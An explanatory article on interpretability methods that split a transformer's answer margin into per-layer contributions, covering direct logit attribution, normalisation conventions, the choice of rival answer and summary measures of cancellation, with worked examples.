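# Measuring how each transformer layer boosts or suppresses competing answers

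## How a transformer scores competing answers

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. Most transformers that generate text are "decoder-only", which means the computation at each position in the text can use earlier positions but not later ones. When a question has two plausible answers, both receive a score, and every layer adds something to each score. The eventual winner's lead may grow at one layer and shrink at the next.

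Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's output from its internal computation. They want to know which layers move the result towards an answer and which move it away. To find out, they need to choose a quantity to measure and define a layer's "contribution" to it. People use "contribution" in at least three senses, which can give different results for the same layer.

### From a prompt to a list of scores

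The unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of" can serve as an example, with *Rome* and *Paris* as the candidate answers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses this sentence to introduce non-experts to a model's internals. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text in its fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single letter. Models split text in different places; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector, called its embedding, and the computation starts from these vectors. The model makes a prediction at every position, but only the one at the last token, "of", concerns the answer.

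The vector at that last position then goes through the layers. Each layer has an attention part and a part called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there. In the notation of most textbook accounts, such as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, this comes to

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

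where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector before layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the output of the attention part and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP part. The sum $a_\ell + m_\ell$ is the layer update. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream, a name and a point of view that go back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Applying the equation once for each of the $L$ layers gives

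$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

so the final vector is the embedding of "of" plus one update per layer. The stream itself does no processing. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel: whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers, unless one of them adds the negative and so deletes it. This also means that the layers are not independent, even though their outputs simply add up. What layer 20 adds depends on what layers 1 to 19 have put into the stream.

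A layer contains two kinds of component. One is the attention head, which computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Only attention heads can bring information about the Colosseum to the position of "of". The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add, so a researcher can study each one separately, but even a fairly small model like Qwen3-4B-Base has 1,152 of them (36 layers of 32 heads).

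An MLP consists of neurons and processes each position separately. In the basic design, each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies a fixed output vector by the result. The MLP's output is the sum of these scaled vectors. One layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

The final normalisation, written $N$ here, rescales the stream after the last layer. One common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The simpler RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square of the entries. Both then multiply each entry by a learned gain. The divisor depends on the whole vector, and therefore on what every layer added, which makes it harder to measure each layer's contribution separately.

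Every token $t$ in the vocabulary also has an unembedding vector $w_t$. Its dot product with the normalised stream is the token's logit, the raw score (some models add a constant for each token):

$$z_t = w_t \cdot N(h_L)$$

Logits can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total over the vocabulary:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

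Some recent models do not simply add up the layer outputs. DeepSeek's V4 models (2026) carry several residual streams in parallel and mix them at every layer, using matrices computed from the model's current state. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) uses a design in which each layer receives a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of their fixed sum. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. In their experiments on a multi-stream model, they freeze the mixing matrices at the values from an undisturbed run. This makes the final state a linear function of the layer outputs again, so it can still be split by layer, but the split then also depends on the convention of freezing the matrices. DeepSeek's V4 models also replace each MLP with a "mixture of experts",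 many smaller networks of which only a few run for any given token. This does not prevent a split by layer, because the outputs of the active experts still add up.

### The answer margin

The probability of *Rome* depends on the logit of every token in the vocabulary, through the sum in the softmax. The ratio of two probabilities does not. Write $S$ for that sum. Then

$$\ln \frac{p_{\text{Rome}}}{p_{\text{Paris}}} = (z_{\text{Rome}} - \ln S) - (z_{\text{Paris}} - \ln S) = z_{\text{Rome}} - z_{\text{Paris}}$$

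because $\ln S$ appears in both terms and cancels. This difference of logits is the answer margin of *Rome* over *Paris*. Its unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. A margin of zero means that the two answers are equally likely, and a negative margin means that *Paris* leads. At 2 nats, as Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, put it, the model favours the right answer by a factor of about seven; at 3 nats the factor is about twenty.

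The margin between two answers does not show how probable either one is overall. Suppose *Rome* has a probability of 60% and *Paris* 3%, and then a third continuation, say "ancient", gains so much that *Rome* drops to 20% and *Paris* to 1%. The probability of the right answer has fallen by two thirds, but the margin has not changed because *Rome* is still 20 times as likely as *Paris*. This is useful for studying how the model separates *Rome* from *Paris*, since a component that raises the logits of all city names equally does not affect the margin. It is a limitation when studying why the model failed to say *Rome* at all.

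Researchers prefer the margin to a difference of probabilities mainly because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and the margin is linear in that stream apart from the normalisation. Both logits are dot products with the same vector, so their difference is too. Probabilities are not linear in the residual stream, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component which adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Ranking layers by change in probability would therefore partly reflect which layers acted when the competing answers had similar probabilities.

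Heimersheim and Nanda also note that the margin can rise because the right answer's score rose or because the rival's fell, and the margin alone doesn't show which. They advise checking the individual scores as well, though a raw logit has no absolute meaning, since adding 1 to every logit changes no probability.

Whether a layer boosts or suppresses an answer can depend on which rival the answer is compared with. Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit of *Rome*, 3 to that of *Paris* and nothing to that of *Athens*. The layer suppresses *Rome* by 1 nat relative to *Paris* but boosts it by 2 nats relative to *Athens*. A claim that a layer suppresses the correct answer is therefore incomplete unless it names the alternative.

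With more than two candidates, one option is to average over the wrong answers. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models to count letters, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer in their test set was always 1, 2 or 3. They measured the logit of the correct count minus the mean logit of the two strongest wrong tokens, which in practice were the other two counts. This measure is still linear in the residual stream, but the average can hide a layer that boosts one wrong count and suppresses the other.

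### Letters, words and longer answers

The derivation above assumes that each answer is one token, and experimenters often design their tasks to make that true. In multiple-choice tests, the answer is usually a letter. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) compare the logits of the tokens A, B, C and D. When they replaced the letters with Arabic or Roman numerals, they made sure that each new label was still a single token. However, a margin between letters measures a preference for "B" over "A", which reflects the model's answer to the question only if the model has connected each letter with the option printed beside it.

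Other experiments use words. Gao and Gao gave models example sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for a pleasant event and "bar" for an unpleasant one, followed by a new sentence to label. Every label except "zorp" was a single token in all three models they studied.

There are two common ways to score an answer of several tokens. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that forbid a model to use a certain word, scores only the first token. This keeps the logit arithmetic exact, but it cannot distinguish two answers that begin with the same token, and the first token of an answer may also begin an unrelated word. Gao and Gao score the full sequence by adding the log-probability of each token given the ones before it, which better measures what the model would write. But the softmax sums no longer cancel after the first token where the answers differ, because the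 model is then continuing two different texts, each with its own sum. The scores also come from several positions, each with its own residual stream. The margin is therefore easiest to split cleanly by layer when each answer is a single token.

### Changing a component to see what happens

The methods described so far only observe a single run of the model. Two kinds of experiment change the run instead. One of them, ablation, replaces a component's output with something uninformative, and the rest of the model then runs as usual. The replacement may be zeros, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt (called resampling). Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zeros, since zero has no special meaning for most components.

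Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run into another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one MLP, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the margin of *Rome* over *Paris* shrinks, that MLP carried some of the difference between the two prompts. The prompt that supplies the vector determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model represents the language, and could miss the components that recall the city.

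### Three meanings of "contribution"

Suppose a model ends up favouring *Rome*, and someone asks what layer 20 contributed.

One way to measure a layer's effect is direct logit attribution, which looks at what the layer writes directly. The layer's update is one term in the sum that makes up the final stream, so it contributes a share of the final margin. The method computes this share by holding the scale of the final normalisation fixed. A positive share counts as boosting and a negative share as suppressing. This covers only the straight path from the layer to the logits. *Direct logit attribution*, a short note by Wendler (2024), shows what this leaves out for a single attention head. Leaving normalisation aside, the head's output $a$ enters the logits as $W_U a + W_U R(a)$, where $W_U$ is the matrix of all unembedding vectors and $R$ stands for all the computation that follows. The first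 term is the direct effect. The second is the indirect effect, which runs through later layers that take $a$ as part of their input.

Another approach is to read the stream after layer 20 as if the model stopped there. The usual tool is the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate state. The result reflects the accumulated work of layers 1 to 20, so we learn little about layer 20 alone unless we compare it with the reading just before that layer. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first midway, and that information the model uses later may not appear as a top-ranked token at all.

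The remaining method is to remove the layer's update and measure how the final margin changes. This change, the total effect, includes the effects of every later layer that would have used the missing output and every later layer that behaves differently without it. It also depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the removed update.

An invented example shows how three correct measurements of the same layer can differ. Earlier layers favour *Paris*, and layer 20 adds 1 nat in favour of *Rome*. Decoding the residual stream after layer 20 still puts *Paris* ahead. When an experimenter ablates layer 20, *Rome*'s final score relative to *Paris* falls by only 0.3 nats, because a later attention layer now adds 0.7 nats more for *Rome* than it did before.

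Compensation of this kind happens in real models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the direct effect and the ablation effect of every attention and MLP layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that call for a fact. They scored the model's top token against the average of the whole vocabulary rather than against one rival, so their figures are not answer margins. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the ablation effect, although one would expect removing a layer to lower the score by at least the layer's direct effect.

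## Splitting the answer margin into layer contributions

Direct logit attribution (DLA) splits the answer margin into one signed term per layer, and it needs only one ordinary run of the model.

The algebra comes from Elhage and colleagues, who worked mainly with small transformers that had no MLPs and dealt with normalisation in an appendix. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to the margin between two specified answers in a trained language model, GPT-2 small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store together and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so *Mary* is the right answer and *John* the rival. Over 100,000 such prompts the margin averaged 3.56 nats, and a margin of that size makes the right answer about 35 times as probable as the rival. Wang and colleagues found some attention heads that raised the margin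 and others that lowered it. Their main experiment counted a head's effect through later MLPs as part of its direct effect, which DLA does not.

### The derivation

Write $c_0$ for the embedding and $c_\ell = a_\ell + m_\ell$ for the update from layer $\ell$. The final residual stream is their sum:

$$h_L = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_L$$

The final normalisation comes next. In full, LayerNorm is

$$N(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu(h)\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(h)} + \beta$$

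where $\mu(h)$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $\sigma(h)$ is the standard deviation, $\gamma$ is the learned gain and $\beta$ a learned bias. The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry.

Most of this formula splits into a sum over layers. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so centring the whole stream gives the same result as centring each update separately and adding them. Multiplying by the gain is also linear, and the bias is the same vector on every prompt. Only the divisor $\sigma(h)$ depends on all the updates together. Elhage and colleagues noted this and proposed merging everything except the divisor into the neighbouring weights.

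DLA takes the value that the divisor actually had in the run, $\sigma^*$, and treats it as a constant. Subtracting the logit of B from the logit of A then gives the margin

$$M = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \frac{u \cdot c_\ell}{\sigma^*} + k$$

Here $u$ is the answer direction, $\gamma \odot (w_A - w_B)$, the difference between the two unembedding vectors multiplied elementwise by the gain. With LayerNorm, the researcher also subtracts the mean of $u$'s entries from $u$, which has the same effect as centring every update. Each term $u \cdot c_\ell / \sigma^*$ is the contribution of one layer, or of the embedding when $\ell = 0$. An update at right angles to $u$ contributes nothing to this margin, however long it is.

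The constant $k$ collects the biases:

$$k = (w_A - w_B) \cdot \beta + b_A - b_B$$

where $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the constants that some models add to each token's logit. It represents a fixed preference for A over B that the model applies to every prompt. No layer produces it, so it should have a line of its own in the results.

The formula is shorter with RMSNorm, which needs no centring and usually has no bias. In a model with RMSNorm and no output biases, $k$ is zero and the margin is the sum of the layer terms.

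### A worked example

The table below shows an invented model with four layers and two candidate answers. All values are already divided by $\sigma^*$, and the model has no bias terms.

| Part of the model | Added to A's logit | Added to B's logit | Contribution to the margin of A over B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.5 | -0.3 |
| Layer 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | -0.2 |
| Layer 2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | +1.2 |
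| Layer 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | -0.6 |
| Layer 4 | -0.5 | -1.4 | +0.9 |
| Total | 3.6 | 2.6 | +1.0 |

A's final logit is 1 nat higher than B's, which makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B. Layer 3 adds more to A's logit than any other layer does, but it suppresses A relative to B because it adds even more to B's. Layer 4 lowers both logits but boosts A relative to B because it lowers B's more. Someone who looked only at A's logit would therefore get the sign of both layers' effects on the margin wrong.

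The order of the contributions matters as well. Adding the last column from the top gives a running margin of -0.3, -0.5, +0.7, +0.1 and +1.0. Layer 2 puts A ahead, layer 3 almost removes the lead, and layer 4 restores it. The total of +1.0 doesn't show these changes, and the next section discusses measures that do.

### What is exact and what is a convention

If the researcher uses the true $\sigma^*$ and leaves nothing out, the terms and the constant add up to the model's margin, up to rounding. Holding $\sigma^*$ fixed when assigning the shares is a convention. Removing a layer's update from the final stream would also change the divisor $\sigma^*$, which would rescale every other term.

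Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters for single attention heads. They subtracted a head's output from the final stream of GPT-2 small, recalculated the normalisation, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the DLA value. Over 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. They also fine-tuned a version of the model with a constant in place of the LayerNorm divisor, and its discrepancy was zero, as it must be mathematically.

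The 49% figure is for single logits, and the error for a margin can be quite different. Suppose a component contributes $C$, the other components contribute $R$ in total, and removing the component changes the divisor from $\sigma^*$ to $\sigma'$. The exact direct effect is then

$$C + R\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^*}{\sigma'}\right)$$

so the error grows with what remains after the removal. In the table, let removing layer 2 shrink the divisor by 5%. For A's logit, $C$ is 1.5 and $R$ is 2.1, and the exact effect is 1.39, an error of about 7%. For the margin, $C$ is 1.2 and $R$ is only -0.2, and the exact effect is 1.21. The margin is less sensitive here because the remaining terms nearly cancel. In a prompt where the other layers strongly favour one answer, it would have no such protection.

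Another shortcut is to leave out the divisor, as Wang and colleagues did when they projected head outputs onto the unembedding vectors of the two names. They noted that the resulting numbers were not properly scaled. Within one prompt the omission is mostly harmless, since every term has the same divisor. But the divisor varies between predictions, as *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out, so an average over many prompts would give some prompts too much weight. Leaving out the gain is riskier. The gain multiplies each entry of the vector by a different number, so omitting it can change the sign of a contribution even within one prompt.

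Besides fixing the divisor, another way to get terms that add up is to compute the margin after each layer, using the divisor of the stream at that point. Each layer is then credited with the change in margin, and the changes add up to the final margin minus the margin at the embedding. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) does this for a token's probability instead of a margin, since DLA terms add up in logits but not in probabilities. The two methods can credit the same layer with different amounts. For example, a long update at right angles to the answer direction has a DLA contribution of zero, but it increases the divisor and so shrinks whatever margin the earlier layers had built up. DLA misses this change, which Nguyen's method would include. This matters for some neurons that act mainly by changing the divisor, discussed in the section on heads and neurons.

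Some models apply another non-linear step after the unembedding. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Gemma-4 models pass every logit $z$ through $30 \tanh(z/30)$, which keeps it between -30 and 30. This preserves the ranking of tokens but changes the distances between them. Logits of 25 and 20 become about 20.5 and 17.5, so a margin of 5 shrinks to about 3. In such a model, DLA splits the margin before this step (5 in this example), but the logarithm of the probability ratio equals the margin after it (about 3).

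### Choosing the rival

A question often has more than two candidate answers. Suppose the invented model has a third, C. The next table gives C's logit contributions and four ways of comparing A with the other candidates.

| Part of the model | Added to C's logit | A against B | A against C | A against the mean of B and C | A against the strongest rival so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Embedding | 0.1 | -0.3 | +0.1 | -0.10 | -0.3 (B) |
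| Layer 1 | 0.9 | -0.2 | -0.5 | -0.35 | -0.2 (B) |
| Layer 2 | 1.2 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.75 | +0.3 (C) |
| Layer 3 | 0.1 | -0.6 | +1.9 | +0.65 | -0.6 (B) |
| Layer 4 | -0.2 | +0.9 | -0.3 | +0.30 | +0.9 (B) |
| Total | 2.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.25 | +0.1 |

A single fixed rival gives the clearest result. If the model might plausibly have answered B instead of A, the column for A against B explains why it didn't. The rival can differ between prompts, for example whichever wrong answer scores highest at the end, as long as it stays the same across all layers for a given prompt.

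Comparing the answer with the mean of the other candidates is useful when no one rival stands out, and the layer contributions still add up exactly to the margin. However, the mean can hide suppression relative to a particular rival. In the table, layer 3 scores +0.65 against the mean even though it suppresses A relative to B. Taking the mean over the whole vocabulary removes any change that affects all tokens equally, but a layer that raises the logits of every city name would still appear to boost *Rome*.

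Reporting all pairs avoids the choice. Four options give six pairs, but the margins of A over B, C and D determine the other three. For example, the margin of B over C is the margin of A over C minus the margin of A over B. The same holds for each layer's contributions.

All these measures have the same form, which He and colleagues write as a weighted sum of logits with one weight per token. A margin has weights of +1 and -1. A comparison between two groups of tokens gives one group positive weights and the other negative weights. Any fixed set of weights defines one direction in the residual stream, and the contributions along that direction add up. If the weights sum to zero, anything that raises all logits equally cancels out.

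The last column breaks this rule. At each layer, it compares A's contribution with that of the rival whose accumulated logit is highest at that point. The rival is B except at layer 2, where C briefly leads B. The column adds up to +0.1, which is neither A's margin over B nor its margin over C. The total is 0.9 less than A's margin over B because layer 2 added 0.9 more to C than to B.

A researcher could instead track A's running lead over the strongest rival and record how it changes at each layer. Those changes add up to the final margin of 1.0, but they are hard to interpret. For example, layer 3 suppressed A by 0.6 relative to B and boosted it by 1.9 relative to C, but it would score +0.2, mostly because B overtook C as the strongest rival.

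### Spelling variants and longer answers

The model's vocabulary may contain several tokens for the same answer, such as *Rome* with and without a capital letter or a leading space. If the prompt clearly calls for one form, it is simplest to use that token and the matching form of the competing answer. Otherwise the researcher has to combine the variants.

Averaging the logits of an answer's different forms keeps the split exact but can misrepresent the answer. Suppose *Rome* has a final logit of 5 and *rome* has a final logit of 1. Their average is 3, but their combined probability corresponds to a single logit of $\ln(e^5 + e^1)$, about 5.02, so the average gives the unlikely form far too much influence.

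A weighted average comes closer. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of the group's final probability that belongs to variant $i$. Then

$$\ln \sum_i e^{z_i} = \sum_i \pi_i z_i + H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi) = -\sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i$ is the entropy of the shares. In the example, *Rome* has 98.2% of the combined probability, the weighted average is 4.93, and the entropy makes up the remaining 0.09. The researcher can hold the shares at their final values, split the weighted average by layer, and list the entropy separately. Like the fixed divisor, the fixed shares are a convention.

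The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as the primer by Ferrando and colleagues explains. Any tokens that two answers share at the start therefore cancel in the ratio of the answers' probabilities. The ordinary margin applies at the first token where the answers differ, but it explains only the choice of that token.

To go further, the researcher has to split the log-probability of each later token. The relation for spelling variants also works for the whole vocabulary, and gives

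$$\ln p_t = \left(z_t - \sum_v p_v z_v\right) - H(p)$$

The part in brackets is the token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, weighted by the final probabilities. With those weights fixed, this difference splits by layer in the same way as a margin, and the entropy is again left out of the split. The researcher runs the model once with each answer, adds up the contributions over each answer's tokens, and subtracts one total from the other.

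Each layer's total combines computations at different positions, so it can mix the choice of an answer with the completion of its name. In one of Nguyen's examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers a question about the capital of Vietnam, and its tokenizer splits *Hanoi* into "H" and "anoi". By Nguyen's probability measure, layer 15 contributes 0.70 to the probability of "H", while for "anoi", layer 16 contributes the most, at 0.59. The model has already read "H" when it predicts "anoi", so the second figure is weak evidence of how it chose Hanoi over another city.

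### Splitting a layer further

A layer's contribution is the sum of an attention term, $u \cdot a_\ell / \sigma^*$, and an MLP term, $u \cdot m_\ell / \sigma^*$. The attention term splits into one term per head, plus one for the attention bias if the model has it. The MLP term splits into one term per neuron. Each neuron's output vector is fixed, so the neuron's contribution is its activation times a number that depends only on the weights, the two answers and the divisor.

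Finer splits are useful because large effects inside a layer can cancel. He et al. found such a case in Qwen3.5-2B, using a prompt stating that a source had not been checked and ending with "The appropriate next action is to". The final layer contributed only +0.7 to the margin of *verify* over *assume*. They then split the answer direction into features, which are directions shared by the unembedding vectors of related words. In that layer, features for verifying and checking contributed +3.5, but features for *assume* and similar verbs, along with others, offset most of this, so a ranking by layer totals would have placed the layer low.

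In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) used the split between attention and MLP to compare training methods. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a string, with examples in the prompt showing which. When the training data started with mostly last-token examples and gradually became balanced, the second layer's attention contributed mainly to first-token answers and its MLP mainly to last-token answers. When the data was balanced throughout, attention contributed strongly to both. These figures measure only the correct token's logit, so they cannot distinguish a component that favours the correct token from one that raises the first and last tokens equally. The margin between the two tokens' logits would distinguish them.

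Attention terms can also be split by the position the head reads from. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so once the attention weights are known, we can calculate how much each position contributes to the margin. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, used this to attribute predictions to words in the prompt. In the simpler version of their method, they add up each position's contributions across all layers and assign the total to the token at that position.

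The difficulty is that the stream at a position soon contains information from other tokens. Ferrando and colleagues therefore developed ALTI-Logit, which estimates for each layer what proportion of the stream at one position came from every other position. Multiplying these proportions through the layers gives the share of each original token in each intermediate vector. In their illustration, the model has read "Once upon a" and is about to predict "time". At one layer, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the other, so its share is

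$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$$

To explain a margin, the method computes a token's contribution to each answer and subtracts one from the other. In one example, GPT-2 small chose between *has* and *have*, and ALTI-Logit attributed the choice to *report*, the noun the verb must agree with. Ferrando and colleagues tested this more widely on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should matter. Their methods ranked that word higher than gradient-based and word-deletion methods did. ALTI-Logit did especially well when the word was far from the verb.

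This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the layer split. An attribution that agrees with grammar is plausible, but a model could reach the right verb from other cues. The proportions are also estimates, because layers transform the information they mix, and a single percentage can't describe that. The method traces only the attention terms back to words, not the MLP terms, so the word scores don't add up to the full margin.

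### Checking that the terms add up

Every analysis should include a check that its terms and constants add up to the margin from an ordinary run of the model. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library that applies the same kind of split to models that score the quality of answers. Its automated tests check that the total matches the model's score to floating-point precision.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, gives an example of an error this check can catch, using a direction associated with refusing a request. The arithmetic is the same as for an answer direction. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the contributions of the heads, MLPs and embedding added up to 3.05 times the true value. The analysis had used the components' raw outputs, but this model normalises the output of each attention and MLP part before adding it to the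 stream. Multiplying each raw output by the normalisation's gain and dividing by its scale brought the ratio to 0.9999. A companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), reports a ratio of 1.0008 for Llama-3.1, which has no such step and needed no correction.

The mistake had also changed the relative importance of the components. The MLPs' share of the total rose from 0.23 to 0.384 with the correction. The error passed Reblitz-Richardson's original test because that test only required a ratio of at least 0.90. The revised test also sets an upper limit of 1.10. This range is still loose for an identity that should hold exactly, and a 10% gap would need an explanation even though it passes.

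Small gaps between the summed contributions and the exact margin can come from rounding, since models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic. He et al. report that the total in their *verify* example exceeds the exact margin of 4.31, and they describe the sum of their terms as an approximation. The absolute gap is a better guide than the ratio, because an error of 0.1 nats is 10% of a margin of 1 but 100% of a margin of 0.1, and close decisions are often the ones researchers most want to explain. Checking the two logits separately also helps, because an omission that affects both answers equally cancels out in their difference.

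## Measures that summarise boosting and suppression

A model with 80 layers produces 81 terms for each prompt, one per layer and one for the embedding. To compare prompts or models, researchers reduce these terms to a few numbers. Every summary omits some information, and two summaries of the same terms can give very different impressions of how much suppression occurs.

### Totals and the running margin

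In the invented model from the previous section, the embedding and the four layers contributed -0.3, -0.2, +1.2, -0.6 and +0.9 nats to the margin of A over B. The positive terms add up to 2.1, the boosting total. The negative terms add up to -1.1, which makes the suppressing total 1.1. With $d_\ell$ for the contribution of layer $\ell$,

$$T^+ = \sum_\ell \max(d_\ell, 0), \qquad T^- = \sum_\ell \max(-d_\ell, 0)$$

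The net total is $T^+ - T^- = 1.0$, which equals the margin if the model has no bias constant. The gross total is $T^+ + T^- = 3.2$. The share cancelled compares the two:

$$1 - \frac{|T^+ - T^-|}{T^+ + T^-} = 1 - \frac{1.0}{3.2} \approx 0.69$$

It is 0 when all the terms have the same sign and 1 when they cancel exactly. Here, 1.1 nats of suppression offset 1.1 of the 2.1 nats of boosting, so 2.2 of the 3.2 nats in the gross total cancel.

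The share doesn't measure size, because multiplying every term by ten leaves it unchanged. It also rises as the margin approaches zero, unless the gross total shrinks too. If a model has a higher share cancelled on hard questions, the reason may be that its margins are smaller there. Reporting the boosting and suppressing totals themselves avoids this problem. Including the embedding also changes the totals. Without it, the suppressing total in the example falls to 0.8 and the net rises to 1.3.

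None of these numbers depends on the order of the layers, but the running margin (-0.3, -0.5, +0.7, +0.1, +1.0) does. If the same five terms came in the order +1.2, +0.9, -0.3, -0.2, -0.6, the totals would be identical, but A would lead throughout. Only the running margin can be used to answer questions such as when A overtakes B.

The totals also don't show whether a suppressing layer lowered A's logit or just raised B's by more. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) looked for cases where a model pushes down the losing answer. For each model, he compared a hundred pairs of positions in ordinary text that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing token still received a positive net contribution, measured against the vocabulary average. It lost because the winner received more, typically by three to five logits, so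 "suppression" relative to the winner in these pairs mostly meant a smaller boost.

### Published measures

There is no standard set of summary measures. Keeping positive and negative contributions apart is an old idea in attribution research. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) separated them for the inputs to a neuron in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, because the two sometimes need different treatment.

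The closest published match to the totals above is in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026), which defines positive, negative, gross and net totals in the same way for paths through a network. It measures cancellation as the gross total divided by the absolute value of the net total, which would be 3.2 in the example. The share cancelled is one minus the reciprocal of this ratio.

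Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use the same formula as the share cancelled and call it the cancellation ratio. However, they sum the patching effects of a single component over prompts rather than summing over layers. Some intervention studies also report a ratio of promotion to suppression based on patching. Neither figure is comparable with one calculated from the direct contributions of layers.

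Other researchers count how many components account for most of a prediction. Gao and Gao's paper on in-context learning reports how many attention heads account for half of a change in the margin, and how many account for 80%. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports an "effective number of contributors". For the prediction of "than" after "The cat is much bigger", this number was about 15 in a specially trained model and about 1,200 in a conventional one. Formulas for an effective number vary. One divides the square of the gross total by the sum of the squared terms, which gives 3.7 for the five terms in the example.

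Such counts depend heavily on how the researcher defines the total. Oskin split the predicted token's logit among 46,080 components of a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, each an MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head. He then ranked the components and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total, using three definitions of "total". The table applies the same definitions to the A/B example.

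| 90% of what? | Parts needed in the A/B example (of 5) | Components needed in Oskin's model (median) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Net total | 1 | 53 |
| Boosting total | 2 | 11,974 |
| Gross total | 4 | 23,971 |

Each case used the same 115 predictions. Oskin argues for the net total because most of the opposing terms come from general upkeep of the residual stream, not from a rival answer. He also removed the 64 highest-ranked components and compared the fall in the predicted token's logit with the average change in other logits. The ratio was 5.5 when he ranked components by signed contribution and 3.2 when he ranked them by absolute size.

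This supports using the signed ranking to find components that favour an answer, although the absolute ranking was bound to do worse because it also selects components that oppose the answer. The figure of 53 means only that the 53 largest positive terms add up to 90% of the net, while thousands of other positive and negative terms nearly cancel. This count is unsuitable for studying suppression because it leaves out the negative terms.

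### Finer splits give larger totals

Suppose layer 3's contribution of -0.6 consists of +0.8 from attention and -1.4 from the MLP. Counting the two separately raises the boosting total from 2.1 to 2.9 and the suppressing total from 1.1 to 1.9. The net is still 1.0, but the share cancelled rises from 0.69 to 0.79 even though the model has not changed.

Splitting a term raises the gross total if the parts have opposite signs and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Treating the whole model as one component always gives a share cancelled of zero.

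Liu and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. They split the contribution of each neuron in the first hidden layer in two ways: into its 128 connections to the next layer, and into the 16,384 paths through the next two layers. The net contribution was the same both ways, but the ratio of gross to net was about three times as high for the paths. Networks trained from three random seeds gave nearly identical distributions. These networks were not transformers, and the factor could be quite different in a language model.

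Oskin's split into neurons and attention channels is also very fine, and it shows a lot of cancellation. In his main model, the opposing terms added up to a median of 20 times the net, or a share cancelled of 0.98. Across 18 models, the median was seven times the net, or a share of 0.93. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.69 in the layer-level example, so they don't show that the real models suppress more.

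Attention and the MLP in the same layer can push an answer's logit in opposite directions. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the study of forbidden words, found that attention in layers 25 to 27 lowered the forbidden word's logit while the MLPs in those layers raised it. A layer total shows only their net effect.

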